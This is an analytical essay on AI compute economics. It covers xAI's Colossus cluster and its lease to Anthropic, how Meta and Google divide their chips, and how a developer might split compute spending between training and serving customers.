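Suppose a developer spends $300 million on a base model and then releases four versions in a year, each with $100 million of new post-training. It has spent $700 million in total. If each version starts again from the base, each has had $400 million of training, but those figures add up to $1.6 billion, more than twice what the developer spent. If each version continues from the previous one, the last has had $700 million of training.

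How to count runs depends on the question. Compute thresholds concern how much training a particular model has had, so the base and all the post-training that shaped its weights should count. For a developer's budget, each dollar should count only once. Denain and Wu's rule therefore counts a shared base a single time, which makes the first release a $400 million run and the other three $100 million runs. If the developer spent $10 billion on compute that year, its largest run was 4% of that. Treating all four releases as one continuous run would raise the share to 7%, although the developer used the same chips.

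Cursor built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, another developer's model. If Kimi K2.5 took one unit of compute, Composer 2 took about four units including that base, and Composer 2.5 took about 6.7. Cursor supplied three of the units for Composer 2 and 5.7 of those for Composer 2.5, and only that compute belongs in its budget. The two Composer models count as separate runs because Cursor released both and did new training for each.

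## xAI's Colossus: an owned cluster built for training and then leased out

xAI trained Grok 4 on Colossus, a pair of data-centre sites near Memphis, Tennessee, that it built for itself. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. Three months later it began renting much of Colossus to Anthropic, a direct competitor. No other large developer has put so much of its hardware in one place, and few clusters have moved so openly from one company's budget to another's.

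### How Colossus grew

xAI started as a tenant. In 2024 it trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s that it rented from Oracle, which Epoch AI estimates would cost about $350 million a year. Colossus 1 opened that September with five times as many chips. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the filing for its stock-market listing, says that the first cluster took 122 days to bring online, inside an existing factory building, and that the first cluster of Colossus 2 took 91.

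| Date | Chips added | H100-equivalents at both sites |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 100,000 |
| By February 2025 | 100,000 of the same generation | 200,000 |
| By the end of 2025 | 30,000 Blackwells | 276,000 |
| October 2025 | 110,000 Blackwells (Colossus 2) | 554,000 |
| April 2026 | 110,000 Blackwells (Colossus 2) | 832,000 |
| Mid-2026 | – | about 1.4 million |
| Early 2027 (forecast) | – | about 1.8 million |

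The chip counts come mostly from company statements and are fairly reliable. The dates are less certain because Epoch AI inferred some of them from satellite images. The third row covers only Colossus 1, and it is unclear whether xAI installed those Blackwells before or after Colossus 2 opened.

Capital spending on Colossus was about $6 billion in 2024. By the end of that year xAI had probably installed around 167,000 chips, or about $36,000 per chip, including servers and buildings. Spending then rose quickly. Tunguz, in *spacex s1 analysis*, puts capital spending on AI at $12.7 billion in 2025. Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* gives $7.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and S&P Global (2026) gives $15.8 billion for the second.

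At the end of 2025, the two sites held about 90% of the computing power xAI used, while Anthropic's largest campus held about 40% of what Anthropic used.

Having the chips in one city doesn't necessarily make them one cluster. SpaceX describes xAI as the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", but its figure of 1.0 gigawatt is the total for both sites. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company had trouble with mismatched chips and with delays in the connections between Colossus 1 and its other data centres. If so, xAI's largest possible run was limited to what fitted in one of the two sites.

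### What the Grok runs occupied

The 20,000 chips used to train Grok 2 may have been most of what xAI had at the time. Epoch AI estimates that the company had between 20,000 and 60,000 H100-equivalents outside Colossus at the end of 2024. If it had as many before Colossus opened, training Grok 2 used between a third and all of its chips.

Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first major model that xAI trained on Colossus. Only Grok 4 has a usable estimate of chip-hours, the 246 million given earlier. xAI said that it trained Grok 4 on its 200,000-chip cluster, but not how many chips the run used at once or how long it lasted. The table gives the average number of chips in use for several possible run lengths, assuming that xAI had 250,000 H100-equivalents in spring 2025, 200,000 of them in Colossus.

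| Length of the Grok 4 run | Average number of chips | Share of xAI's chips |
|---|---|---|
| 51 days | 200,000 | 80% |
| 90 days | 114,000 | 46% |
| 122 days | 84,000 | 34% |
| 180 days | 57,000 | 23% |

xAI's description fits the first row best. But pre-training could have run on half the cluster and reinforcement learning on all of it, in which case the peak was 80% and the average much lower. It is reasonable to think that Grok 4 took up more of its developer's chips than GPT-4.5 did, which started at about 40% of OpenAI's fleet. xAI also had fewer customers to serve. But all of this rests on xAI's vague public statements.

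The annual share is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the length of the run. Given the dates above, xAI had roughly 3.1 billion H100-equivalent hours available in 2025. Grok 4 used about 8% of them, or less if some of its training took place in 2024, which is within the 6% to 10% range for GPT-4.5. Even a developer that could give most of its chips to one model seems to have used more than 90% of the year's compute for other things.

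Less is known about Grok 5. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's May filing, which describes the model as "currently being trained at COLOSSUS II". In April, that site had about two-thirds of the two sites' combined computing power, so the run could have used at most that share at the time.

### Capital spending and compute use in SpaceX's accounts

SpaceX's filing makes it possible to compare what an owner spends on chips with what it uses. It doesn't give total compute spending, but Epoch AI picked out the parts that changed from 2024 to 2025:

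- depreciation of GPUs rose by $1.67 billion;
- infrastructure and cloud computing for R&D rose by $1.44 billion;
- infrastructure and cloud computing for serving customers rose by $0.41 billion.

These increases add up to $3.5 billion. Epoch AI estimates the 2024 amounts at about $300 million for depreciation of Colossus 1, which was open for only four months that year, and $300 million to $1 billion for rented chips. Adding these to the increases puts xAI's 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion to $4.8 billion, including some infrastructure for the social network X, which belongs to the same division.

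Capital spending on AI that year was about three times as much. Epoch AI assumes that xAI depreciates its chips over six years. On that assumption, only about 5% of the $6 billion spent on Colossus in 2024 became an expense that year, and the rest pays for computing until about 2030. xAI built so fast that training began within months of the spending, but the chips will do most of their work years later.

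Grok 4's share therefore depends heavily on the denominator. Epoch AI's estimate of $490 million for Grok 4 is 3.9% of the division's capital spending in 2025 and 10% to 12% of its compute spending, compared with the 8% share calculated from chip-hours. The share of compute spending is too high because the $490 million is based on about $2 per chip-hour, while xAI's own costs averaged about $1.40. At xAI's average, Grok 4 cost about $350 million, or 8% of compute spending, which matches its share of chip-hours.

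SpaceX's own measure of capacity, "nameplate compute draw", also does not show how much computing the company does. It is the number of installed GPUs multiplied by the power each can draw, and SpaceX notes that it does not represent actual power consumption or utilisation.

### The lease to Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026 that it would take all the capacity at Colossus 1, more than 220,000 GPUs. Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed in a filing that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower payments for the first two months while the capacity came online. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the total at nearly $45 billion over three years. At $15 billion a year, the lease costs more than twice what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025.

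The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that SpaceX was moving its training to Colossus 2 and Anthropic would use the capacity mainly to run Claude for subscribers. So a cluster built for training became one for inference. Mixed chips and slow links to other sites matter much less for inference, because different groups of chips can serve different customers.

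The $15 billion figure is out of date. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms in the two companies' filings.

| | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full monthly payment | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Total | about $45 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
| End of term | May 2029 | 2029 |
| Earliest notice | after three months | January and March 2027 |
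| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

The higher rate applies once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. It comes to about $37 billion a year.

SpaceX's third-quarter accounts are consistent with a lease partway between the two rates. A "Customer B" provided 34.5% of its revenue, or $5.03 billion ($1.68 billion a month). Bloomberg reported that the customer is Anthropic, though SpaceX's filing doesn't name it. Anthropic disclosed $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the same quarter, without naming the supplier. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out the match but doesn't treat the two sums as the same money. If they are, SpaceX received about half of Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute bill for the quarter.

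These chips are expensive to rent. The June terms covered about 325,000 GPUs. If those were the 230,000 at Colossus 1 plus 95,000 Blackwells at Colossus 2, they amounted to about 516,000 H100-equivalents, and the rent was $3.32 per H100-equivalent hour. Three-year contracts cost $1.30 to $1.60 an hour in August 2025, and Epoch AI reports that prices rose by about 30% in 2026. Anthropic was therefore paying roughly 60% to 95% above the going rate for a long contract. Anthropic says in its own filing that its short-term compute costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year commitments.

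Google also agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October for 110,000 GPUs, which works out to about $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour if the GPUs are Blackwells. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports a lease to Reflection AI, a model developer, for $150 million a month through 2029.

If Anthropic's October terms are priced between its June rate and Google's, $3.1 billion a month pays for 0.9 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents. With the other two leases, tenants would have 70% to 90% of the 1.8 million that Epoch AI forecasts for early 2027. SpaceX would be left with 200,000 to 500,000 for its own models, fewer than xAI had at the end of 2025. This calculation is rough, and the forecast may be too low given how much SpaceX has been spending. But *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) also suggests that SpaceX is favoring leasing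 over its own models. It reports that renting out compute now brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue and that Musk has sidelined internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine.

### One run on three sets of books

Repeating the Grok 4 run on 200,000 H100s would take a developer 51 days, or 246 million chip-hours. The cost would depend on how the developer got the chips.

An owner that paid $36,000 per chip and writes it off evenly over six years has 52,560 hours to spread the price over:

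$36,000 ÷ 52,560 hours ≈ $0.68 per chip-hour

Electricity and cooling add about 14 cents, under the same assumptions as the earlier example. This brings the cost of the run to about $200 million, excluding staff and the cost of capital.

A developer that rents at a market price of $2, just for the run, pays $492 million.

The third developer signs a three-year lease on all 200,000 chips at $1.30 per chip per hour. It owes the full rent of $2.3 billion a year, or $6.8 billion in total, whether or not it uses the chips. If it keeps them busy the whole time, the training run's share of the rent is $320 million. If it uses them only half the time, each useful chip-hour costs $2.60 and the run costs $640 million. The lease is cheaper than market rent if the chips are busy at least 65% of the time.

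| Basis | Price per chip-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's depreciation and electricity | $0.82 | $200 million |
| Long lease, all hours used | $1.30 | $320 million |
| Market rent | $2.00 | $492 million |
| Long lease, half the hours used | $2.60 | $640 million |
| Long lease, no other use for the chips | – | $6.8 billion |

The last row is an extreme case, but it shows why few companies would sign such a lease for one run. A developer needs customers or experiments to fill the other 1,044 days. An owner faces the same risk of idle chips, having paid $7.2 billion before training anything.

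The owner's $200 million is also too low a figure for judging whether the run is worth doing, because an owner with tenants waiting gives up rent by using the chips itself. At the $3.32 per chip-hour that Anthropic was paying under the June terms, 246 million chip-hours would bring in about $820 million. If SpaceX trained a new model the size of Grok 4 now, the lost rent would be about four times the cost of depreciation and electricity. That may be why Musk told engineers, according to Udinmwen, that wasting GPUs was a firing offence.

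### Whose chips they are

The capital spending behind Anthropic's lease is in SpaceX's accounts, mixed with spending on chips that SpaceX uses itself or rents to others. Capital spending alone would therefore suggest that Anthropic trained its models with almost no compute. This may change a little if Anthropic sets up its own data centres, as Forlini reports it plans to do.

The opposite mistake is to count the same chips twice. SpaceX's fleet was about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. Anthropic had about 1.19 million at the end of 2025, and adding about 200,000 at its Indiana campus and 516,000 from SpaceX gives 1.9 million. The two fleets total 2.8 million, not 3.3 million, because the 516,000 are in both.

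Estimates can also double-count money. In the example above, the owner paid $7.2 billion for the cluster, and the tenant on the long lease pays $6.8 billion in rent. An estimate of "AI investment" that adds capital spending to compute spending would count $14 billion for a single cluster, even though the owner recovers its money through the rent. Long chains of leases make the double counting worse. For example, Google rents chips from SpaceX while renting out some of its own to Anthropic.

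Epoch AI publishes separate estimates of who owns chips and who uses them. For xAI's use, it assumes that the company used all of Colossus until May 2026 and subtracts what SpaceX rents out after that. The same subtraction works for calculating a training run's share. If SpaceX trained a model on 300,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2026, the run used 21% of the chips SpaceX owned but 34% of those it hadn't leased to Anthropic. The second figure is the peak chip share, because SpaceX couldn't have used the leased chips for the run.

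### Who can move the chips, and how fast

Before the lease, xAI could move chips between training and serving as quickly as its engineers could make the switch. Now SpaceX has to wait to get the leased chips back. If it gives notice on its first agreement with Anthropic in January 2027, when it is allowed to, those chips would return by early April. It can give notice on the second in March and would have those chips by the end of May. Musk wrote on X about the original terms, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic’s." SpaceX told the US securities regulator that if the agreements ended, it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models.

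Anthropic has more freedom from day to day. During the lease, it presumably decides which of its models run on the chips and whether to use them for training or serving. If it moves customers' requests to Colossus from chips at Amazon or Google, it can train on the chips this frees up. A lease on an inference cluster can therefore lead to a larger training run at another site, and no filing would show the link.

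However, the 90-day notice period is a risk for a large training run. If SpaceX gave notice on the first day of a run as long as GPT-4.5's, Anthropic would lose the chips with about a month of training left. It could save its progress and continue on other chips, but only if it could find a cluster of similar size. Inference is easier to move in stages, which is another reason to use short leases for inference and longer ones for training.

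Anthropic seems to see the SpaceX capacity this way. Its filing describes replacing short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own dedicated sites open. Cape Fear Advisors expect Anthropic to drop the SpaceX agreements first, because they are the most expensive per month and the only ones Anthropic names that either side can end on 90 days' notice. But they also note that most of the capacity that depends on other companies' financing, facilities or approvals won't arrive until after September 2027. If SpaceX took its chips back in the spring, Anthropic might have to divert chips from its own research to keep serving customers.

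## Meta and Google: large capital budgets that mostly serve other purposes

xAI built Colossus to train its own models, and until it took tenants it could have used almost all of those chips for training. Meta and Google also own most of the chips they use, but theirs have to run social networks, advertising and, at Google, a cloud business. The companies' AI laboratories, Meta Superintelligence Labs and Google DeepMind, get only part of the total.

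### Llama 3.1 405B, a run from 2024

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, its largest language model at the time, in July 2024 and published unusually full figures for the run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that pre-training used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on up to 16,384 H100s in a cluster of about 24,000. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours for the model, equivalent to 78 days on all 16,384 chips. Utilisation was 38% to 43% in the main training set-ups. Dividing total FLOP by total chip-hours gives an average utilisation of only 35%, so some of the chip-hours probably went to interruptions and other stages.

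At $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost $62 million. Epoch AI reports that one-year rental prices for H100s fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024. Even at the older price, the run would have cost $93 million. Meta (2025) reported capital spending of $39.23 billion for 2024.

| Measure of the run | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rent ($62 million) | Meta's 2024 capital spending | 0.16% |
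| Purchase price of its chips ($655 million) | Meta's 2024 capital spending | 1.7% |
| Chips in use | Fleet planned for the end of 2024 | 2.7% |
| Chip-hours | All of Meta's running AI chips in 2024 | about 1% |
| Chip-hours | The AI laboratory's chips in 2024 | about 2.4% |

The purchase price assumes $40,000 per chip, as in earlier examples. The planned fleet comes from Meta (2024), which aimed to have 350,000 H100s and a total of nearly 600,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2024. The last two rows use Epoch AI's estimates that Meta had 562,000 H100-equivalents running at the end of 2024, with 248,000 of them allocated to its AI laboratory. They also assume that the average over the year was 60% of the year-end figure, as it would be for a fleet that tripled smoothly. The laboratory's allocation is very uncertain, and Epoch AI's range for it would put the run's share between 1.2% and 4.7%.

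The 0.16% is so low partly because the 2024 budget mostly paid for other years' computing. Meta's history of its infrastructure (Meta, 2025) dates its two 24,000-chip clusters to late 2023, so the chips that trained Llama 3.1 probably came mainly from an earlier budget. Depreciation and amortisation on everything Meta owned came to $15.5 billion in 2024, or 40% of its capital spending. xAI had a similar gap. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the AI chips Meta owned at the end of 2024 were still in transit, in storage or awaiting installation.

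### Meta's shift towards its laboratory

In January 2025, Meta planned to spend $60 billion to $65 billion on capital projects that year, most of it on its "core business" rather than generative AI. This doesn't show how Meta would divide its chips, because the core business also buys ordinary servers and buildings. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of capital spending goes to AI and 51% goes to the core business. The core business's share consists of the 30% not spent on AI and 21% spent on recommendation systems, which leaves 49% for generative AI. Generative AI would then get 70% of the AI spending, even though most of the total went to the core business. But the core business could have taken far more than 51%, which would leave much less for generative AI.

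Later in 2025, Meta hired many leading researchers for its new laboratory, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". Epoch AI estimates that the laboratory's compute quadrupled over the year, to 996,000 H100-equivalents. The laboratory's share of the chips that Meta owned and was running rose only from 45% to 52%, so most of the increase came from growth in Meta's whole fleet. The true share at the end of 2025 could have been anywhere from a third to four-fifths.

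Meta had $115.8 billion of operating cash flow and $43.6 billion of free cash flow in 2025, which implies capital spending of about $72 billion. VectorShift's *2025 Q3 summary* of an investor call reports that Meta expected spending on the laboratory, AI in the core business and non-AI needs to grow in 2026, with the laboratory's needs growing fastest. By the third quarter of 2026, capital spending had nearly doubled from a year earlier, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

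Meta's capital spending far exceeds the cost of one training run, but it also leaves out some of the compute the company can use. Starting in August 2025, Meta signed deals to rent capacity from Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius. Epoch AI estimates their combined value at $7 billion to $8 billion a year once they are fully running. VectorShift notes that Meta no longer counts the construction costs of a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl as capital spending. Meta pays 20% of the remaining costs and records its share under another heading.

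Meanwhile, the compute behind Meta's released models fell. The model card for Llama 4, released in April 2025, lists 7.38 million chip-hours, according to ConductAtlas' *Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Energy Disclosure*. That is less than a quarter of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. At $2 per chip-hour, Llama 4's total comes to $15 million, or 0.02% of Meta's capital spending in 2025. Meta also trained a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, on 32,000 H100s but never released it, so that run counts as research here. Someone who used capital spending to predict Meta's largest final run would have expected it to nearly double in 2025.

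### How Google divides its compute

Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said about half of the company's machine-learning compute would go to Google Cloud in 2025. The company's guidance for 2026 was "just over half". It is unclear whether Google measures this share in electrical power, money or computing speed.

That doesn't mean outside customers rent half of Google's AI chips. Google Cloud also runs Gemini, DeepMind's family of models, for businesses that pay for subscriptions or connect their own software to it. Epoch AI counts this work as DeepMind's compute because it serves DeepMind's models. It estimates that such work takes 35% of the Cloud half, and that DeepMind's research and consumer products take 57% of the other half:

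50% × 35% + 50% × 57% = 46%

The table applies these middle estimates to the 3.42 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks Google had running at the end of 2025.

| Use | Share | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini for business customers | 17.5% | 600,000 |
| Other cloud customers | 32.5% | 1.11 million |
| DeepMind's research and consumer products | 28.5% | 970,000 |
| Google's other internal uses | 21.5% | 740,000 |

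DeepMind's share passes 50% only if Gemini's business customers use more compute than all of Google's other internal work, and Epoch AI guesses that they use less. Google Cloud's half of the company's compute was around 2 million H100-equivalents at most, and Gemini probably used less than 1 million of that. Anthropic's inference for all its customers probably took less than 1 million, and both Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to have more business customers than Gemini.

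The internal half is harder to divide. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported $16.8 billion in 2025 for "Alphabet-level activities", most of which seems to be shared AI research. OpenAI's R&D expenses that year were about $19 billion, and Google's own chips cost it less than OpenAI pays to rent chips, so DeepMind may have had as much research compute as OpenAI or more. But the $16.8 billion also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy.

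The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training and research use about 40% of all Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with Ashkenazi's statement, because together the two figures would leave only 10% of the total for search, advertising, maps, consumer use of Gemini and everything else outside Cloud. Epoch AI's range for DeepMind's overall share, 32% to 67%, is wide enough to allow for either source being somewhat wrong.

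### What Google has disclosed about Gemini

Google has published very little about the size of its training runs. Cottier and colleagues estimate the amortised cost of Gemini Ultra (2023) at about $30 million. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes synchronised training across several pods, each with 8,960 TPU v5p chips (TPUs are Google's own AI chips), in more than one data centre, but it doesn't give the number of pods or the length of the run.

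By peak speed, one of these pods equals about 4,200 H100s. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that DeepMind had 420,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, so a run on 10 pods would have used 10% of them. A run would have needed 40 pods to match the 40% share that GPT-4.5 took up when it started. Nothing in the report indicates whether the number of pods was closer to 10 or 40.

Google can train across several sites, so the size of its largest building doesn't limit its largest run. Each pod works through its own part of the data, and the pods combine their results at every step. The links between sites therefore carry much less traffic than the links inside a pod. Meta is adapting its own software for similar training at Prometheus, a one-gigawatt cluster that spans several data-centre buildings, weatherproof tents and rented space nearby.

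### What the other chips do

Recommendation systems are probably the largest competing use of Meta's compute. Facebook once ranked posts from a few hundred friends, but with short videos it has to choose from everything people upload, separately for each viewer. Meta built its first clusters of 4,000 GPUs for this work. A typical training job used only 128 GPUs, so the demand comes from many jobs rather than one large run. Serving recommendations also takes chips, and by early 2024 Meta was running AI models hundreds of trillions of times a day.

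Over a year, time spent on Facebook rose 5% and time spent on Instagram videos rose 30%, and Meta has credited much of that growth to better recommendations. Analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 guessed that recommendation systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs. Meta hasn't published the share.

Advertising relies on similar models and brought in $160.6 billion in 2024, or 98% of Meta's revenue. Meta designed its own chip, MTIA, for recommendation inference and uses it mainly to serve ads. Google's advertising business is even larger than Meta's, but the number of chips it uses is not publicly known. The 740,000 H100-equivalents in the table would have to cover advertising, translation, maps, self-driving cars and all of Google's other machine learning outside DeepMind.

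Cloud customers, including Anthropic, have a firmer claim on Google's chips because they have contracts. Google can therefore end up spending money on chips that are used to train a competitor's model.

### From a group's capital spending to one run

Meta's 2025 budget illustrates how the sum shrinks at each step. The calculation uses the 70% AI share from Epoch AI's example and assigns 52% of that to the laboratory. It then spreads the cost over 5.5 years, the working life Meta now assumes for certain servers, and assumes that the largest run uses 6% of the laboratory's compute for the year, as GPT-4.5 did at OpenAI.

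| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Capital spending | $72.2 billion |
| AI chips and data centres | $50.5 billion |
| The laboratory's part | $26.3 billion |
| One year of use | $4.8 billion |
| Largest run | about $290 million |

The run comes to 0.4% of the capital spending. The estimate of the laboratory's compute budget is too low in one respect, because the laboratory also uses rented chips and chips from earlier years. Even so, it is almost 20 times the cost of Llama 4's chip-hours at market rent. The first two percentages are also little better than guesses, and an error in either one changes the estimate proportionally. For OpenAI, by contrast, the calculation could start from a reported compute bill, which doesn't include buildings for an advertising business or chips for someone else's models.

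### Can a group divert its chips?

A company's total spending would matter more if it could freely assign its chips to one training run. A developer that rents has to find a provider with spare capacity, agree a price and perhaps wait for a new building, whereas Google could reassign chips it already runs. If Google put a tenth of its end-of-2025 fleet on one model for 122 days at 35% utilisation, the run would reach about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a third more than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. This would take about a fifth of DeepMind's own allocation and no chips from advertising.

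In 2024, Meta emptied five working data centres and put a cluster of 129,000 H100s in them within months. Yee Jiun Song, who runs engineering for Meta's infrastructure, called it "extremely expensive" to take down data centres in use (Oladimeji, 2025, *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers*). His teams had to move thousands of racks without disrupting Meta's apps.

But Meta mainly diverted space and electricity. According to ZenML's *Scaling AI Network Infrastructure for Large Language Model Training* (2025), a summary of a talk by Meta engineers, Meta removed the non-AI servers and filled the halls with GPUs. It still had to obtain the H100s. Having buildings with power is an advantage, since they can take years to develop, but xAI opened its first cluster of 100,000 chips in 122 days without any data centres to empty.

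It is also doubtful that Meta ever used its whole cluster for one full run, and Epoch AI suspects the same. ZenML reports that training for Llama 4 began on 32,000 GPUs and grew to about 100,000 in the same job. But 100,000 GPUs would supply the 7.38 million hours behind the released Llama 4 models in about three days, so the larger job must have been brief or for a model that Meta didn't release. Those 100,000 chips were about 40% of the laboratory's estimated fleet at the end of 2024, roughly the share that OpenAI, which rents its chips, had given GPT-4.5 when its run began.

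Moving chips between uses is harder than one might assume from the totals. Meta adds five or six types of hardware a year, and it admits that the mix makes work hard to move and leaves some machines underused. MTIA chips designed to serve ads would be little help in training a large language model. Reinforcement learning may make it easier to borrow chips from other uses, since rollouts can run on scattered chips when customer demand is low, but neither Meta nor Google appears to have disclosed a large run that worked this way. Google doesn't publish how many chips its runs use, so it could have moved chips from other work to a Gemini run without outsiders noticing.

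## Anthropic and the $100 billion example: dividing compute between training and serving

OpenAI and Anthropic have no search engine or social network to run, so serving users is the main competing use for the chips their researchers want. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an example of how a developer might divide $100 billion a year between training and serving (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). He said the numbers were stylised rather than Anthropic's own.

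The $100 billion is yearly compute spending, not capital spending or the price of a cluster. At Amodei's rough figure of $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, it pays for 7 to 10 gigawatts. Anthropic doesn't spend that much yet, but its compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 ran at almost $40 billion a year. If that spending keeps growing at the fourfold yearly rate that You estimates, it will reach $100 billion a year in spring 2027.

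### Half for training, half for customers

In the example, $50 billion of compute serves customers and generates $150 billion of revenue. The other $50 billion goes to training, by which Amodei means all research and development, not just final runs. Revenue exceeds the compute bill by $50 billion, which he counts as profit because the example leaves out staff and other costs.

Each dollar spent on serving brings in $3, so the gross margin is 67%. The company makes a profit whenever training's share of compute is smaller than the gross margin. At 60% training it would make a profit of $20 billion, and at 70% it would lose $10 billion.

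Amodei argues that no developer can keep putting all its compute into training or all of it into serving. A company that only trained models would have no revenue, so it couldn't raise money or sign contracts for the next year's chips. If it only served its current models, rivals would overtake them and customers would leave. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) finds that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. This figure probably overstates how fast the company would lose business if it stopped training, since many customers switch to a new Claude model simply because it is available. But if there were no new Claude model, some of them would surely switch to a competitor's.

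Between the extremes, he relies on returns that grow with the logarithm of compute, so each doubling of training compute improves the model by about the same amount. Raising training spending from $50 billion to $70 billion is only a 1.4-fold increase, or about half a doubling, and it takes away $20 billion of serving compute that could have brought in $60 billion.

Logarithmic returns don't imply an even split by themselves. Suppose each doubling of training compute is worth a fixed amount, V, to the company, and that customers would pay for all the serving it can offer. It should then move money into training until the last dollar there is worth the $3 it would earn from customers:

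V ÷ (0.69 × training spending) = 3

The best amount to spend on training is $50 billion if V is $104 billion, and $70 billion if V is $146 billion. A moderate disagreement about the value of a better model can therefore move the best share from 50% to 70%, and nobody has published a good estimate of V.

The formula also gives training a dollar amount that doesn't depend on the total budget. If the budget doubled to $200 billion and V stayed the same, training would still get $50 billion, which would be a quarter of the total instead of half. Amodei's view that training takes a large fraction at any scale holds only if V grows with the business. That is plausible, because a better model is worth more to a company with more customers.

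### Chips come before customers

A developer can choose a target for the split, but Amodei thinks demand determines the actual split. The company has to order its chips well before it knows how much compute customers will use. The table varies only demand, keeping his figures of $100 billion of compute and $3 of revenue per dollar spent on serving.

| Revenue | Serving | Left for training | Profit |
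|---|---|---|---|
| $75 billion | $25 billion | $75 billion | −$25 billion |
| $100 billion | $33 billion | $67 billion | 0 |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $225 billion | $75 billion | $25 billion | $125 billion |

A company that overestimates demand loses money but has plenty of chips left for research, while one that underestimates demand makes a large profit but has little compute left to train its next model. A high training share can therefore reflect disappointing sales rather than confidence in research.

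Larger compute orders carry more risk. Amodei worries that a company could commit to buying an enormous amount of compute in 2027 because it expects extremely capable AI by then, and go bankrupt if the AI arrives a year late. When Dwarkesh Patel pressed him on why he didn't buy far more, he answered that Anthropic's purchases were already comparable to those of the biggest companies in the field.

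Anthropic's commitments have since become public. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts them at $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026 and about half the total due before 2031. Anthropic had far less contracted revenue still to come, $13.8 billion, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that its customers can leave at any time. However, Anthropic can draw on $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

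A company that runs short of compute can also buy more at short notice, an option the example leaves out. Anthropic did so in the third quarter of 2026, when $5.0 billion of its compute came under short-term commitments, probably mostly from SpaceX. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million and mainly blamed this compute. Excluding stock-based pay and charitable charges, its operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. Anthropic seems to have protected its research and earned less, unlike the company in Amodei's example, which gives up research and earns more when it has too few chips.

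### When inference can replace training

Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI, reached a similar split with a different argument. A developer can often get answers of the same quality with less training compute if it uses more compute on each answer, for example by letting the model reason for longer or make several attempts and keep the best. Erdil argued that when training and serving compute can substitute for each other in this way, a developer should use comparable amounts of both.

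The simplest case is an even trade, in which using ten times the inference makes up for cutting training to a tenth. Training spending multiplied by inference spending then stays constant for a given quality and number of answers. The table sets this constant so that the cheapest combination costs $100 billion.

| Training | Inference | Total | Training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $250 billion | $260 billion | 4% |
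| $25 billion | $100 billion | $125 billion | 20% |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | $100 billion | 50% |
| $71 billion | $35 billion | $106 billion | 67% |
| $150 billion | $17 billion | $167 billion | 90% |

A developer that spends too little on training can save a lot on inference by training more, and one that spends too much on training can save a lot by training less and spending more on inference. Near the middle, the split barely affects the total cost. Spending two-thirds on training costs only 6% more than an even split, so the argument rules out training shares of 5% and 95% but can't show whether the share is 50% or 70%.

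The best split also changes if offsetting a tenfold cut in training takes more or less than a tenfold increase in inference. If it takes 100 times the inference, training should get two-thirds of the total. If it takes only about three times the inference, training should get one-third. In general, the ratio of training to inference spending should equal the number of tenfold increases in inference needed to offset one tenfold cut in training.

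The argument fails where developers can't substitute extra reasoning for training compute. Extra reasoning rarely helps a model recall a fact it never learned, and a programmer won't wait a minute for a one-line code suggestion. Even on tasks where reasoning helps, the gains level off, so a very small model can't match a large one however long it reasons.

The answer also depends on what counts as training. Erdil's trade is between training a model and running it, but most of the R&D budget goes to experiments. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $480 million on final runs, $1.8 billion on inference and $5 billion on all R&D compute. Under the even-trade rule, it spent too little on training relative to inference if only final runs count, and too much if all R&D compute counts. Experiments can count as training if they improve models or make them cheaper to run, but then there is less reason to assume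 an even trade.

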